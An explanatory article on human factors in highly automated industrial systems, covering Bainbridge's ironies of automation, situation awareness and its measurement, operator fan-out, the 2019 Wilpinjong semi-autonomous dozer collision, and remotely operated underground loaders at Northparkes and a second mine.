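# Human operators in highly automated industrial systems: monitoring, handover and situation awareness

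## What operators of automated machinery do, and the terms used to study it

A highly automated industrial system is a machine or plant that does its routine work without direct human control. Oil refineries and nuclear power stations have run largely this way for decades. Driverless haul trucks, self-driving underground loaders and ships supervised from shore are more recent. All of them still have operators, who supervise or control the machinery on site or from a control room that may be far away. How well operators do this depends partly on their skill and partly on things other people designed, such as the displays, the alarms and the division of work between person and machine. Researchers study these influences in human factors, the discipline concerned with fitting technology to the people who use it.

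### The work that remains

In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan describes the operator's role as supervision and splits it into six functions: planning what the machine will do, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience.

*Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes operators who run underground loaders from the surface at Northparkes, a copper and gold mine in New South Wales. Each loader drives itself between a drawpoint, where it picks up broken ore, and a bin, where it tips its load. The operator sets up the work by choosing which drawpoint the loader visits next, and can cap its speed where the roadway has deteriorated. Between these choices, the operator watches the loaders, usually three at a time. A breakdown is an exception, and the operator responds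 by reworking the sequence of drawpoints.

An operator takes over in every cycle to fill the bucket, using joysticks, pedals and a camera view. Driving a machine by hand from a distance is called teleoperation, and a machine that performs part of its work cycle alone and needs a person for the rest is called semi-autonomous. Filling the bucket in every cycle gives the Northparkes operators a lot of practice at manual control, whereas an operator at a steady chemical plant may go weeks without touching a control that the automation normally handles.

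Operators who move from a cab to a control room on the surface also lose information that nobody had to design, such as the sound of the engine and the feel of the wheels slipping. They get only what a screen or loudspeaker carries. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues count this loss, together with the loss of manual practice, among the reasons operators respond late when they need to intervene.

### Bainbridge's argument

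*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the work that automation leaves to operators is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Her central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on the person supervising it.

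Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. Designers also make errors, which cause operating problems. But the rest of the argument depends on the fact that designers can remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose to suit a person. One version of this was later named "clumsy automation", in which the machine does the easy work in quiet periods and leaves the hard work in busy ones, sometimes with the added task of switching the automation on and off.

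Operators are left mostly with monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

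Operators also lose knowledge. They learn how a plant behaves by trial and error, and can recall what they learned readily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practice gives them little of this knowledge. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

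The remaining task, monitoring, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research dating back to Norman Mackworth's 1950 work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which holds the readings steady until the fault is too large to correct.

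A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person and with more variables, then asks a person to check that the computer is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator cannot check the decisions in real time and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company has already concluded that human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, it is also unclear whether to accept the operator's answer or the computer's when they disagree.

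Monitoring an automated process is very boring, yet it carries a lot of responsibility. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) describes one plant where operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual control unless managers were there to stop them.

Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds also require an automatic response. For other failures, operators need practice, either through a short period of hands-on control in each shift or on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either, and she thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions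 lack. The most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on training.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument with examples, and some of its steps are more secure than others. Operators lose practice wherever they rarely have to take over; she noted herself that frequent alarms give them plenty of experience. The "impossible task" depends on the computer working at a speed or complexity that people can't match. That describes a chemical process with many interacting variables better than a loader driving down a tunnel, which a person can follow well enough on a screen, at least one loader at a time.

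*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument beyond automation. Training, procedures and design are also used to control variation in how people work, but according to the paper, few of them would succeed if people could not vary what they do.

### Situation awareness

The feel for the process that Bainbridge described is now usually called situation awareness. The standard definition comes from the American engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

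An operator in charge of a storage tank sees that it is 85 per cent full and that the level is rising (perception). She infers that the outlet valve is shut, although it should be open at this point in the job (comprehension). She works out that the tank will overflow in about twenty minutes (projection). An operator can fail at any of these three levels. A colleague who reads the same gauge correctly but thinks that the tank is meant to be filling has failed at comprehension.

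Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, examined 14 systematic reviews from fields such as healthcare, driving and construction, and all 14 referred to Endsley's definition. Some critics, however, regard situation awareness as a mere label for a variety of mental activities. Others object that the levels suggest a one-way sequence, when the real process is a cycle in which expectations guide where people look and what they see then changes their expectations. In the tank example, an operator who is sure that the outlet is open has little reason to check it.

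The concept is still useful for design if one asks exactly what is missing. Charles Billings did this in his opening commentary to the conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, eds., 1995), using Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation perfectly, attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could reach with the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator has. If expert operators consistently fall short of what is attainable, either the system presents its information badly or nobody has taught them where to find it and how to read it. If the attainable falls far short of the ideal, the usual reason in complex systems is that the information never reaches the operator in a usable form, which more training will not fix.

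Endsley's definition describes one person's awareness, but much industrial work involves several people and machines. A control-room operator sees a pressure reading, a worker outside hears gas escaping, and the control software registers a valve as closed. Distributed situation awareness is awareness spread across people and machines in this way, with none of them holding all of it. Studying it means examining how information moved, or failed to move, between them. Two related terms cover only the people. Team situation awareness is the combined awareness of all the members, and shared situation awareness is the part they have in common. A team can do well with modest overlap as long as each member gets the right information in time.

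### Control loops and information loops

Engineers use "loop" to mean a control loop, in which information flows from sensors to whoever or whatever is in control, and instructions flow back to the valves, motors or brakes. Someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives news and isn't expected to act on it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people who promote AI decision systems profit from confusion between the two meanings, because "human in the loop" suggests human control where there may be none.

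In industry, a person can have information about a machine or control over it without having both. A worker underground who hears on the radio that a loader is approaching has information about it but cannot steer it. An operator with an emergency stop button and a frozen video picture can stop the machine but cannot see what it is doing. Billings required that operators be both informed of a system's operation and involved in it if they are to stay in command.

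The out-of-the-loop problem is that people intervene more slowly or less well when they have been watching automation instead of doing the task. Wilson and colleagues point out that Endsley and Esin Kiris, who wrote about the problem in 1995, meant mainly the information loop, although the name suggests a lost connection to the controls. The operator's controls still work, but the operator no longer knows what the machine has been doing and why, and has often lost some of the skill to do the task by hand.

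### Inattention, over-trust and mode error

The vigilance decrement is the gradual decline in detection of rare signals as people spend longer watching for them. Bainbridge's half hour is therefore best read as a rough guide, not as the point at which attention stops.

Over-trust means relying on automation more than its reliability warrants. Researchers also call it complacency when it shows as poor monitoring. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The effect can look just like a vigilance decrement, but a rest break, which helps a tired operator, does nothing for one who sees no need to look. Over-trust is also hard to establish, because an operator who seldom checks a machine that almost never fails may be trusting it about the right amount, and will still probably miss the failure when it comes.

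Poor monitoring is only one form of overreliance on automation. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give the example of a system that brakes a mine vehicle when it detects a pedestrian. Drivers and pedestrians who count on the brakes may take less care to keep apart, which would offset some of the safety the system was meant to add. Too little trust is also harmful. Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore or disable a device.

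A mode error is acting as if a machine were in one operating mode when it is in another. Suppose an operator believes that a loader is under manual control and lets go of the joystick, expecting the loader to stop. If it is in automatic mode, it keeps driving. The error comes from the operator's wrong belief about who has control, not from an equipment fault or a lack of skill. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003), an automated system should give users enough information to know its operating mode, intent, function and output, and should alert them if they manually select a mode that could be unsafe.

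### Stages and degrees of automation

"Automated" covers very different arrangements. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four stages, in the order a person would deal with a problem: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. If a reactor overheats, for example, automation at the first stage collects the temperatures and highlights the unusual ones. At the second stage, it combines them into a diagnosis, such as a failing coolant pump. At the third, it selects a response, such as cutting the feed, and at the fourth it moves the valve.

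Each stage can have more or less automation. MITRE, a US research organisation, summarises a scale by Endsley and Kiris that runs from no automation to full automation through three intermediate steps. The system may suggest an action and leave the decision to the person; it may decide and act once the person agrees; or it may decide and act unless the person vetoes it. If the operator is looking elsewhere, a system that needs consent waits, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead.

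The degree of automation combines both ideas, rising when a machine does more within a stage and when it takes on later stages. It only ranks systems, and there is no agreed way to rank, for example, a plant with complete automatic diagnosis and manual valves against one with crude diagnosis and a little automatic action. Experimenters vary the degree of automation to test whether people take over less well as it rises. However, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with critics that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

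### Two kinds of handover

In a handover of control, control passes between automation and a person, in either direction. In a shift handover, one crew passes responsibility and information to the next. Both require someone to take over a situation that is already under way. Bainbridge's account of operators arriving early for their shifts in manual plants shows how long that can take.

A shift handover comes at a known hour, and the outgoing operator can answer questions and mention that a pump has been sounding odd. But automation may give up control without warning, in the middle of a fault, and the operator taking over learns only what the displays show. Passing control from person to machine is also hazardous, because the effects of a wrong setting made then may not appear until much later.

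The same technology can make handover between shifts easier and handover between operator and machine more frequent. At Northparkes, loaders run from the surface keep producing through the shift change. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, this removed the time pressure and gave crews longer for handover and planning. But control of these loaders passes back and forth between operator and machine on every trip.

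### Measuring situation awareness

Nobody can observe awareness directly, and the three common ways of getting at it fail in different places.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask the operator what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Moens and colleagues judge it the best-supported method at present. It requires a simulation, because a working refinery cannot be frozen. The questions must also fit the task, so the result depends on how well experts chose them, and a question may draw the operator's attention to the thing it asks about, such as a coolant pump. A variant, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), asks questions while the work continues, which adds to the operator's load.

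The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks operators to rate their own awareness after the task. It is cheap and works almost anywhere, but people cannot report what they failed to notice, which makes it nearly unusable for some purposes. Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence, and that the outcome can influence them because an operator whose shift ended well tends to remember having understood it. Confidence is still worth measuring, since an operator who is wrongly sure of the situation will not look for more information.

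Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour, such as reaction times, errors or eye movements, without interrupting the operator's work. But performance and situation awareness may be two different things, according to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*. An operator may press the right button out of habit, or understand a fault completely but have no time left to correct it. Eye tracking records where people look, but people don't always take in what they look at. Bainbridge's operators copied numbers into a log without noticing what they were.

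Accident investigators also have to rely on inference from behaviour. Billings warned that it is circular to conclude from an operator's error that the operator had lost situation awareness, and then to give that loss as the cause of the error. To avoid this, an investigator needs separate evidence of what the operator could see and hear at the time, and of what the displays left out.

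## One operator supervising several bulldozers: the 2019 Wilpinjong collision

At about 1.40 pm on 27 May 2019, a bulldozer with nobody on board reversed into an excavator at Wilpinjong, a Peabody Energy coal mine near Mudgee in New South Wales. The excavator's driver was in the cab but was unhurt. A trainee was supervising three bulldozers from a trailer, with an experienced operator alongside as trainer. The fullest account is the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), which has enough detail to check what each person could have known and when.

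### How the dozers worked

Wilpinjong uses bulldozers, or dozers, to push away the rock on top of the coal. The working area that day was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide and contained 30 strips called slots. A dozer pushes rock forward along its slot, reverses to the back and pushes again.

The operator assigns a dozer to a slot, plans its pushes and drives the first push by teleoperation to register the terrain. The dozer then works by itself, and the operator can leave it alone as long as it is working normally. It stops when it finishes the job, and it stops and waits if it fails to move as planned. It also stops after 12 passes without intervention, and the operator has to reconnect before it will continue.

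The trailer has the same controls as a dozer cab, plus extra monitors. Each dozer has four cameras, three facing forward and one facing back. When the operator selects a dozer, its four views fill the main screen, and a small side panel shows two views from each of the others. Another display can show the whole area from above. The mine started with one semi-autonomous dozer in 2015, increased to three in 2017 and added a fourth in 2018. The fourth dozer was under maintenance on the day of the collision.

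Two digital boundaries surrounded the area. The outer one, part of Leica MineOPS, raised an alarm when any vehicle with Leica equipment crossed it, but did not stop the vehicle. The inner one, part of Caterpillar's MineStar system, stopped any semi-autonomous dozer that tried to leave. Neither protected a manned machine already inside, and the work required an excavator there to clear the ground where the dozers reversed, at the foot of the highwall (the standing rock face behind the slots).

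Normally the excavator worked in one half of the area and the dozers in the other, and then they swapped. The excavator piled loose rock into a ridge, or windrow, behind the slots. Under the mine's procedures, the windrow marked the edge of the active dozer area, and no manned machine was supposed to enter an active slot. Separation inside the boundaries therefore depended on the windrow and on people telling each other where they were.

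### 27 May 2019

The excavator was a 120-tonne Hitachi, the smallest model the mine used in the area. It had no MineStar equipment, and its Leica unit was not working because a sensor on the boom was damaged. As a result, neither the dozers nor the operator's screens received its position.

At the start of the shift, the excavator driver could see a windrow between the highwall and slot 16. He worked along the northern part of the highwall, scraping off loose rock and throwing it behind the slots to form more windrow. At about 10.30 am a production supervisor and a mine examiner inspected the area, and the supervisor sent the driver to the top of the highwall to build a safety bank along the edge. He built it, refuelled and stopped for a meal at about 12.30 pm.

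The investigators counted at least five remote-control movements and activities involving the dozers between 6.30 am and 1.30 pm that day, a number they described as unusually high.

After the meal, the driver, the trainee and the trainer discussed the rest of the shift. The driver said that he would scrape down loose material and then move to the southern area to clear the ground behind the slots. They did not go over where each dozer was working. Dozer 2003 was in slot 16, towards the north, about 50 metres from dozers 2002 and 2010 in the south, but the driver believed that all three had moved south during his break.

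He started again at 1.30 pm from the northern end and worked south, with the highwall on one side and the windrow on the other. Building the safety bank had left loose rock hanging on the face, so he scraped as he went. The windrow stopped short of slot 16.

The operator in the trailer was watching dozer 2002 until dozer 2010 stopped and needed input. The operator switched to dozer 2010 and began looking for the fault. Dozer 2003 finished a push and started back towards the highwall at about 7 kilometres per hour, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's earlier release, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019). The excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered slot 16, facing away from dozer 2003.

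Dozer 2003 hit the rear of the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the highwall. The dozer kept reversing towards its programmed position and struck the excavator several more times before its tracks began to slip. The control system stopped the dozer after five seconds of slipping, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

The driver had tried to radio the operator, his only means of stopping the dozer, but he was on the wrong channel and there was other radio traffic. By the time he got through, the dozer had stopped. The collision had damaged the excavator's ladder, so he had to stay in the cab until someone drove the dozer away. The investigators noted that the ripper box, the part at the back of the dozer that struck the excavator, was at about the height of the excavator's cab.

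### What each person could have known

Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, discuss the collision under the heading "loss of situation awareness". They say the information was available but the displays did not present it helpfully. They don't blame the operator, and call it "entirely understandable" that someone fault-finding on one dozer missed what another was about to do. But, as Billings warned, the collision itself cannot be used as evidence that somebody had lost awareness.

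Before work resumed, the people in the trailer could look up where the dozers were, and the driver had just told them that he would be moving south. They could have worked out from this that he might pass behind slot 16, although the regulator does not record whether he mentioned starting from the north.

Once the bulldozer was moving, the position display didn't help the operator because it didn't show the excavator. An aerial camera could have shown the bulldozer getting closer to the excavator during the ten minutes or so he spent moving it to slot 16. But nobody had reset the regional cameras, although the procedures required it, and their picture shared a screen with the Leica system.

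That left only the side panel, which showed two small views from dozer 2003. At 7 kilometres per hour, a dozer reverses 20 metres in about ten seconds. The operator would have had to glance at the right view during those seconds while dealing with a different dozer that had stopped and needed help. The trainer could have looked too, but was there to instruct. The investigators did not list the trainee's inexperience as a cause.

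The driver had less information. His cab had no display of dozer positions, the heaped rock blocked his view of the dozers, and he was facing the wall he was scraping. His only physical cue was the windrow, and a gap in a windrow is a poor warning because ground without one looks like ground where no work is under way. He thought he knew where the dozers were, so he didn't use the radio to ask.

The investigators also faulted the supervisors for failing to notice that the windrow was missing or damaged. This criticism is harder to judge because the gap may not have existed at the 10.30 inspection. The driver had seen a windrow at slot 16 that morning, and the regulator does not establish when it disappeared. The windrow was an unreliable barrier anyway because the dozers moved so often.

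"Loss" is therefore a misleading word for what happened to the driver. After lunch he had a wrong picture of where the dozers were, and no instrument in his cab could correct it. In Pew's terms, the awareness he could attain was far below the ideal. The operator could have attained a little more awareness than he or she had, but only by glancing at the right moment. Distributed situation awareness describes the case better. The dozers' positions were available in the trailer and the driver knew his own, so one more sentence in the conversation after the meal would have combined the information.

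### Causes and changes

The regulator named five contributing factors:

- neither the dozers' control system nor the operator could see where the excavator was
- the windrow was absent
- the heaped rock restricted the driver's view
- the driver and the operator had not established where all the dozers were working
- workers had received inconsistent training in the latest procedures.

Two decisions about risk lay behind these. The mine's risk assessment had not covered whether more dozers, moving more often, called for more safeguards. It had listed collision avoidance as a possible safeguard for manned machines, but the mine decided this was not reasonably practicable. These findings are fairly credible because Peabody had little reason to invent them. It had its own representatives on the investigation team, and the mine had started the underlying analysis itself, with an independent facilitator.

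After the collision the mine installed the equipment. A Peabody spokeswoman told Mining Monthly that the new measures were in place before the regulator published its report in October. The installation, which had been considered impracticable in May, therefore took a little over four months at most. The regulator advised other mines to ask "why not" when considering a safeguard, instead of asking why they should add it.

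The excavator and the dozers now track each other's positions by high-precision GPS. An alert sounds when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre of rotation, and the dozer stops automatically at 20 metres. A dozer also stops if the excavator enters its active slot. At the speed dozer 2003 was travelling, a dozer would cover the five metres between alert and stop in less than three seconds, which gives a person hardly any time to react, so the protection comes from the automatic stop. An operator can override the stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer that has stopped at the boundary.

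Everyone entering the area now carries a portable device that can stop all semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. The working area on the day of the collision was about 330 metres from corner to corner, so one device would have covered all of it. The driver could have used it to stop the dozers himself instead of relying on a radio, but to avoid the first impact he would still have needed to know that a dozer was coming.

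The mine also gave the aerial camera its own screen, required at least two slots between manned equipment and an active dozer, and set a point on the access ramp where any machine entering or leaving requires a conversation with the operator. It now relies on the excavator's positioning equipment rather than windrows, although a broken sensor had already disabled one such system on this excavator. The operator's pre-start checklist now includes confirming that the proximity system is active.

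### Trials of what a remote dozer operator needs

Before the collision, researchers had studied what people need to operate a bulldozer remotely. Mining3's *Semi-autonomous bulldozer* explains that the mining industry was interested in distances of around 1,000 kilometres, where communication delays add to the difficulty. J. J. Dudley's 2014 University of Queensland thesis reported trials with different combinations of visual, sound and motion cues, designed with bulk pushing at surface coal mines in mind. In their summary of the trials, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that picture quality had the largest effect on performance and that motion added no further benefit. They give no separate finding for sound.

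More recent work on other vehicles supports the same conclusion about motion. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology compared driving from inside a vehicle with remote driving, with and without simulated motion. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) reports that simulated motion had no measurable benefit at low speed, and that people drove significantly worse remotely than from inside the vehicle, with or without it. It is still unclear whether motion helps at higher speeds, but that matters little for dozers.

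Feedback through touch may be more useful. *Enhancing excavation performance and situational awareness* (2025) tested electro-tactile feedback, mild electrical stimulation of the skin, with 62 people operating a virtual excavator. It reduced their workload, made them more aware of hazards at the remote site and improved their control, especially when the task was demanding. Because the study simulated digging, its results only suggest that such feedback might help operators pushing rock with a real dozer.

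In all these trials, someone drives one machine by hand, as the Wilpinjong operator does on the first push. Nobody was driving dozer 2003, and a sharper picture on the main screen would only have given the operator a better view of dozer 2010.

### How many machines one person can supervise

The number of machines that one operator can supervise effectively is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as one of several measures of how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. A common version of the formula is

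FO = NT/IT + 1

NT is neglect time, the time a machine can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT is interaction time, the time the operator takes to bring its performance back up. For example, if a machine can run for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention (made-up numbers), the operator has time to deal with four others while it runs, so the fan-out is five.

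This assumes that each machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that machines often wait, either because the operator is busy with another machine or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They added the waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If the machines in the example also wait 30 seconds each time, the fan-out drops from five to three. Waiting lowers the fan-out, even though the operator can help one machine while another waits, because a waiting machine is already performing below the acceptable level. A fleet that spends a lot of time waiting is therefore too big, even if the operator eventually gets to every machine.

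Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated military drones. A drone waited an average of 264 seconds when its operator failed to notice that it needed attention, and 35 seconds when it was queuing behind another. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting time in the calculation cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how the software supported the operator.

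The 36 per cent drop came with the most automated software, which armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed it. People struggled most with a version that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is weak evidence, but the pattern of an operator absorbed in one problem while another develops closely resembles what happened at Wilpinjong.

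Cummings and Mitchell stress that even the extended formula gives an upper limit. In the first example, an operator with five machines would be busy every second, with no allowance for two machines stopping at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, which in the example would limit the operator to three machines. The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent, and the experiment could not isolate the time people take to reorient themselves when they switch machines.

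A fleet can also keep up its output while the operator's awareness gets worse. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a fan-out formula to estimate that one pilot could manage about 10.6 drones inspecting buildings, then tested six experienced pilots in a simulation. Going from 5 drones to 10 reduced the number of points inspected per drone only slightly, from 39.6 to 38.2, but the pilots' scores on SAGAT questions about the state of the drones fell from 0.86 to 0.63 out of 1. With 15 drones, the scores were only slightly lower, at 0.61, but output fell to 32.1 points per drone. The sample is tiny, but most of the professional pilots thought that five drones was realistic for real flights.

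Fan-out has a bigger gap where safety is concerned, because it counts only the occasions when a machine needs help with its own task. It would have counted dozer 2010, which had stopped safely, but not dozer 2003, which was working as planned (neglect time, in the formula's terms) until it hit the excavator.

Counting safety checks as interactions is one way to include such hazards. If the operator had been required to look at the rear camera before every reversal, the neglect time would have been at most one push instead of up to twelve, and one person could have supervised correspondingly fewer dozers. The regulator's account gives no neglect or interaction times for the dozers, so nobody can calculate from it whether three was too many. Since the collision, the automatic stop has taken over part of that check, which makes it easier to justify leaving a dozer alone for twelve passes.

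At another mining operation with semi-autonomous dozers, one person also supervises up to four. According to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, its operators trained extensively, starting with two dozers and gradually working up to four. Training this way tests how many machines each operator can handle under real conditions, which no formula does, but a hazard as rare as an excavator in the wrong slot might never come up during the training.

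## Loaders run from a control room in underground mines

An underground loader at Northparkes needs its operator on every trip, whereas a dozer at Wilpinjong could make 12 passes before anyone had to attend to it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited ten mines in four countries. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023), they count more than 50 mines that have installed loaders like Northparkes's since 2006.

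### The work cycle

The operator takes control at the drawpoint, returns it to the automation once the bucket is full, and can fill other loaders' buckets while the first loader is away. These handovers always happen at an expected place, and normally nothing is wrong, so they are much easier than the sudden ones Bainbridge had in mind.

Handovers are also very frequent. Pettersson and Raschperger (2024), in *Real life simulations in target environment*, simulated six loaders using records from working automated mines. Pettersson works for Epiroc, which makes such machines. The simulated mine was a block cave, like Northparkes, where miners undercut the ore so that it collapses and loaders can collect it from below. Filling a 15-tonne bucket took 40 seconds, and a loader moved on average 225 or 292 tonnes an hour, depending on which side of the tunnel it loaded from, or 15 to 19 buckets an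 hour. An operator who filled every bucket for three loaders would take control 45 to 58 times an hour, or about once a minute, and would spend 50 to 65 per cent of the time filling. With four loaders, filling would take 67 to 87 per cent of the time.

Northparkes let its crews decide how many loaders each operator should run. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that one person could control four, but the mental load was too tiring and three worked best. The estimate fits this fairly well, since the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cited found that performance fell once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. It is a rough estimate, though. It borrows another mine's layout, assumes that nothing goes wrong and leaves out planning, radio calls and the time it takes to get one's bearings in a different tunnel. (The basic fan-out formula, which allows no slack, gives four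 to six loaders on the same figures.)

Three loaders per operator is still common. Sandvik (2026), whose system Northparkes uses, announced that the large mining contractor Byrnecut now uses Sandvik automation for loading at most of its operations. The version in Byrnecut's latest orders lets one operator control up to three loaders, according to Global Mining Review's *Sandvik receives AutoMine® orders from Byrnecut for five underground mine sites*.

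The Northparkes crews also organised the work differently. Some gave each of the three operators on shift three loaders of their own, while others let any operator take any loader. With shared loaders, a free operator can take over from a busy colleague but may not know that a particular loader has been slipping at a particular drawpoint. The mine could compare output between crews, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues don't say which arrangement did better.

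### Replacing lost cues at Northparkes

The Northparkes case study draws on a site visit and interviews with operators, safety staff and the project manager. The project manager also co-wrote the study, which aimed to explain a success, so it is a better guide to what the mine changed and why than to what went badly. The mine began trials in 1998, started installing the current system in 2010 and, by Haight and Burgess-Limerick's count, succeeded on its third attempt.

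Each operator has three screens. The first shows the state of the whole system, and the operator uses the second to locate loaders, choose drawpoints and take manual control. The third shows video from the front or back of a loader, next to a diagram of the loader between the tunnel walls. The system draws this diagram from laser scans.

Operators kept hitting the walls while they were loading by hand. Someone suggested that the laser scanners the loader already carried for navigation could also measure the distance to the walls during manual driving. The walls in the diagram now change colour when the loader gets close, and the loader brakes automatically before it hits them.

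Wheel slip was a similar problem. Remote operators could hardly tell when the wheels were spinning, and spinning damaged them. The mine added a slip sensor, and the wheels in the diagram now change colour when the loader's wheels slip. Both changes give the operator the fact they need at that moment, next to the picture they are already watching. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that the two changes reduced equipment damage but give no figures.

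If operators press the bucket too hard on the ground before loading, the front wheels lift and slip. One operator judged the right moment by watching the video picture shake as the bucket touched down, a cue that nobody had designed. The mine was planning to install high-definition cameras, and good image stabilisation could remove this cue, which designers would only learn about by asking operators.

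The loaders sent operators too many fault alarms. Many were useful to engineers setting up the system but not in daily production, and operators had to acknowledge each one. The alarms came steadily rather than in a flood, but so few mattered that operators got used to dismissing them, and on at least one occasion someone failed to react to a critical error. The mine then reduced the number of alarms.

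The loaders also have microphones, but the operators leave the sound off because the noise bothers them more than the information helps.

Most of these changes came from the users. Operators kept a list of faults and wishes, and the manufacturer had staff on site who could act on it. When dust on the cameras and scanners kept stopping the loaders, the designers began looking into on-board cleaning systems, while the crews found a way to wash the dust off with water.

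Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that remote operators still pick up less ore per bucket, on average, than drivers in the cab. People they spoke to also suggested that remote operators let their loaders drive too fast over rough roads because they cannot feel the bumps, which adds to maintenance. Capping the speed on a rough stretch helps, but only once someone has noticed that the road there is rough.

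Touch signals might replace some of what operators used to feel. *An XR-Based System for Enhanced Spatial Awareness in Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (2026) describes a test in which people drove a robot remotely with touch signals that indicated the direction of nearby obstacles. They drove 23 per cent faster in narrow corridors, probably because they no longer had to keep searching the edges of the video. Mine managers would want to know whether such signals also prevent damage, since operators who feel safer may speed up and hit the wall just as often.

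### A study of a second mine

*Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, a World Mining Congress paper by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, examines an underground mine that began automating its loaders in 2022. The researchers visited in February 2024, observed the work for three days and interviewed ten people: five control-room operators, two members of the automation team, a dispatcher, an electrician and a site operations supervisor. They sorted what they saw and heard into themes and analysed decisions with a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps from noticing that something needs attention to acting on it.

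Operators disagreed about which signs meant they needed to act. They commonly named camera and sensor faults, but only some mentioned conditions in the mine itself. They also relied on the system to alert them to anything abnormal. It had no audible alarms, only camera views, machine readings and indicators like traffic lights.

Operators got the rest of their awareness from talking to people, especially at shift handover. They had all the relevant information to pass on, but some handed over more thoroughly than others, and the researchers saw that operators had little time for it.

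Wi-Fi dropouts, which the researchers attributed to server problems, kept interrupting work during their visit. Based on experience at several automated mines, Pettersson and Raschperger assumed in their simulation that network trouble stops each loader for about 96 seconds an hour. These stops cut the simulated mine's output by less than 3 per cent. The dropouts during the researchers' visit seem to have been much worse, since operators could not work consistently on those days.

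Tyre slip was a problem here too. Operators could not see the road well enough to prevent it, so the mine fitted another camera to the back of the loader. Northparkes had used a sensor instead, which is probably better for an operator with three loaders because it detects the slip itself. A camera helps only if the operator is looking at the right picture and can judge the road from it.

Operators felt isolated. They rarely spoke to the drivers of the manual loaders, which worked in a separate area, and the underground crew was on a different shift. A weekly meeting was supposed to bring people together, but some operators had lost interest in it. Those who had worked underground missed swapping tasks with colleagues.

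The operators' views on workload varied. One found it about the same as driving a loader manually. Another found it higher, mainly because it was hard to concentrate after a long period of monitoring. A third pointed out that conditions underground had put pressure on manual drivers. Some of the difference may come from the number of loaders each operator ran, which ranged from one to three.

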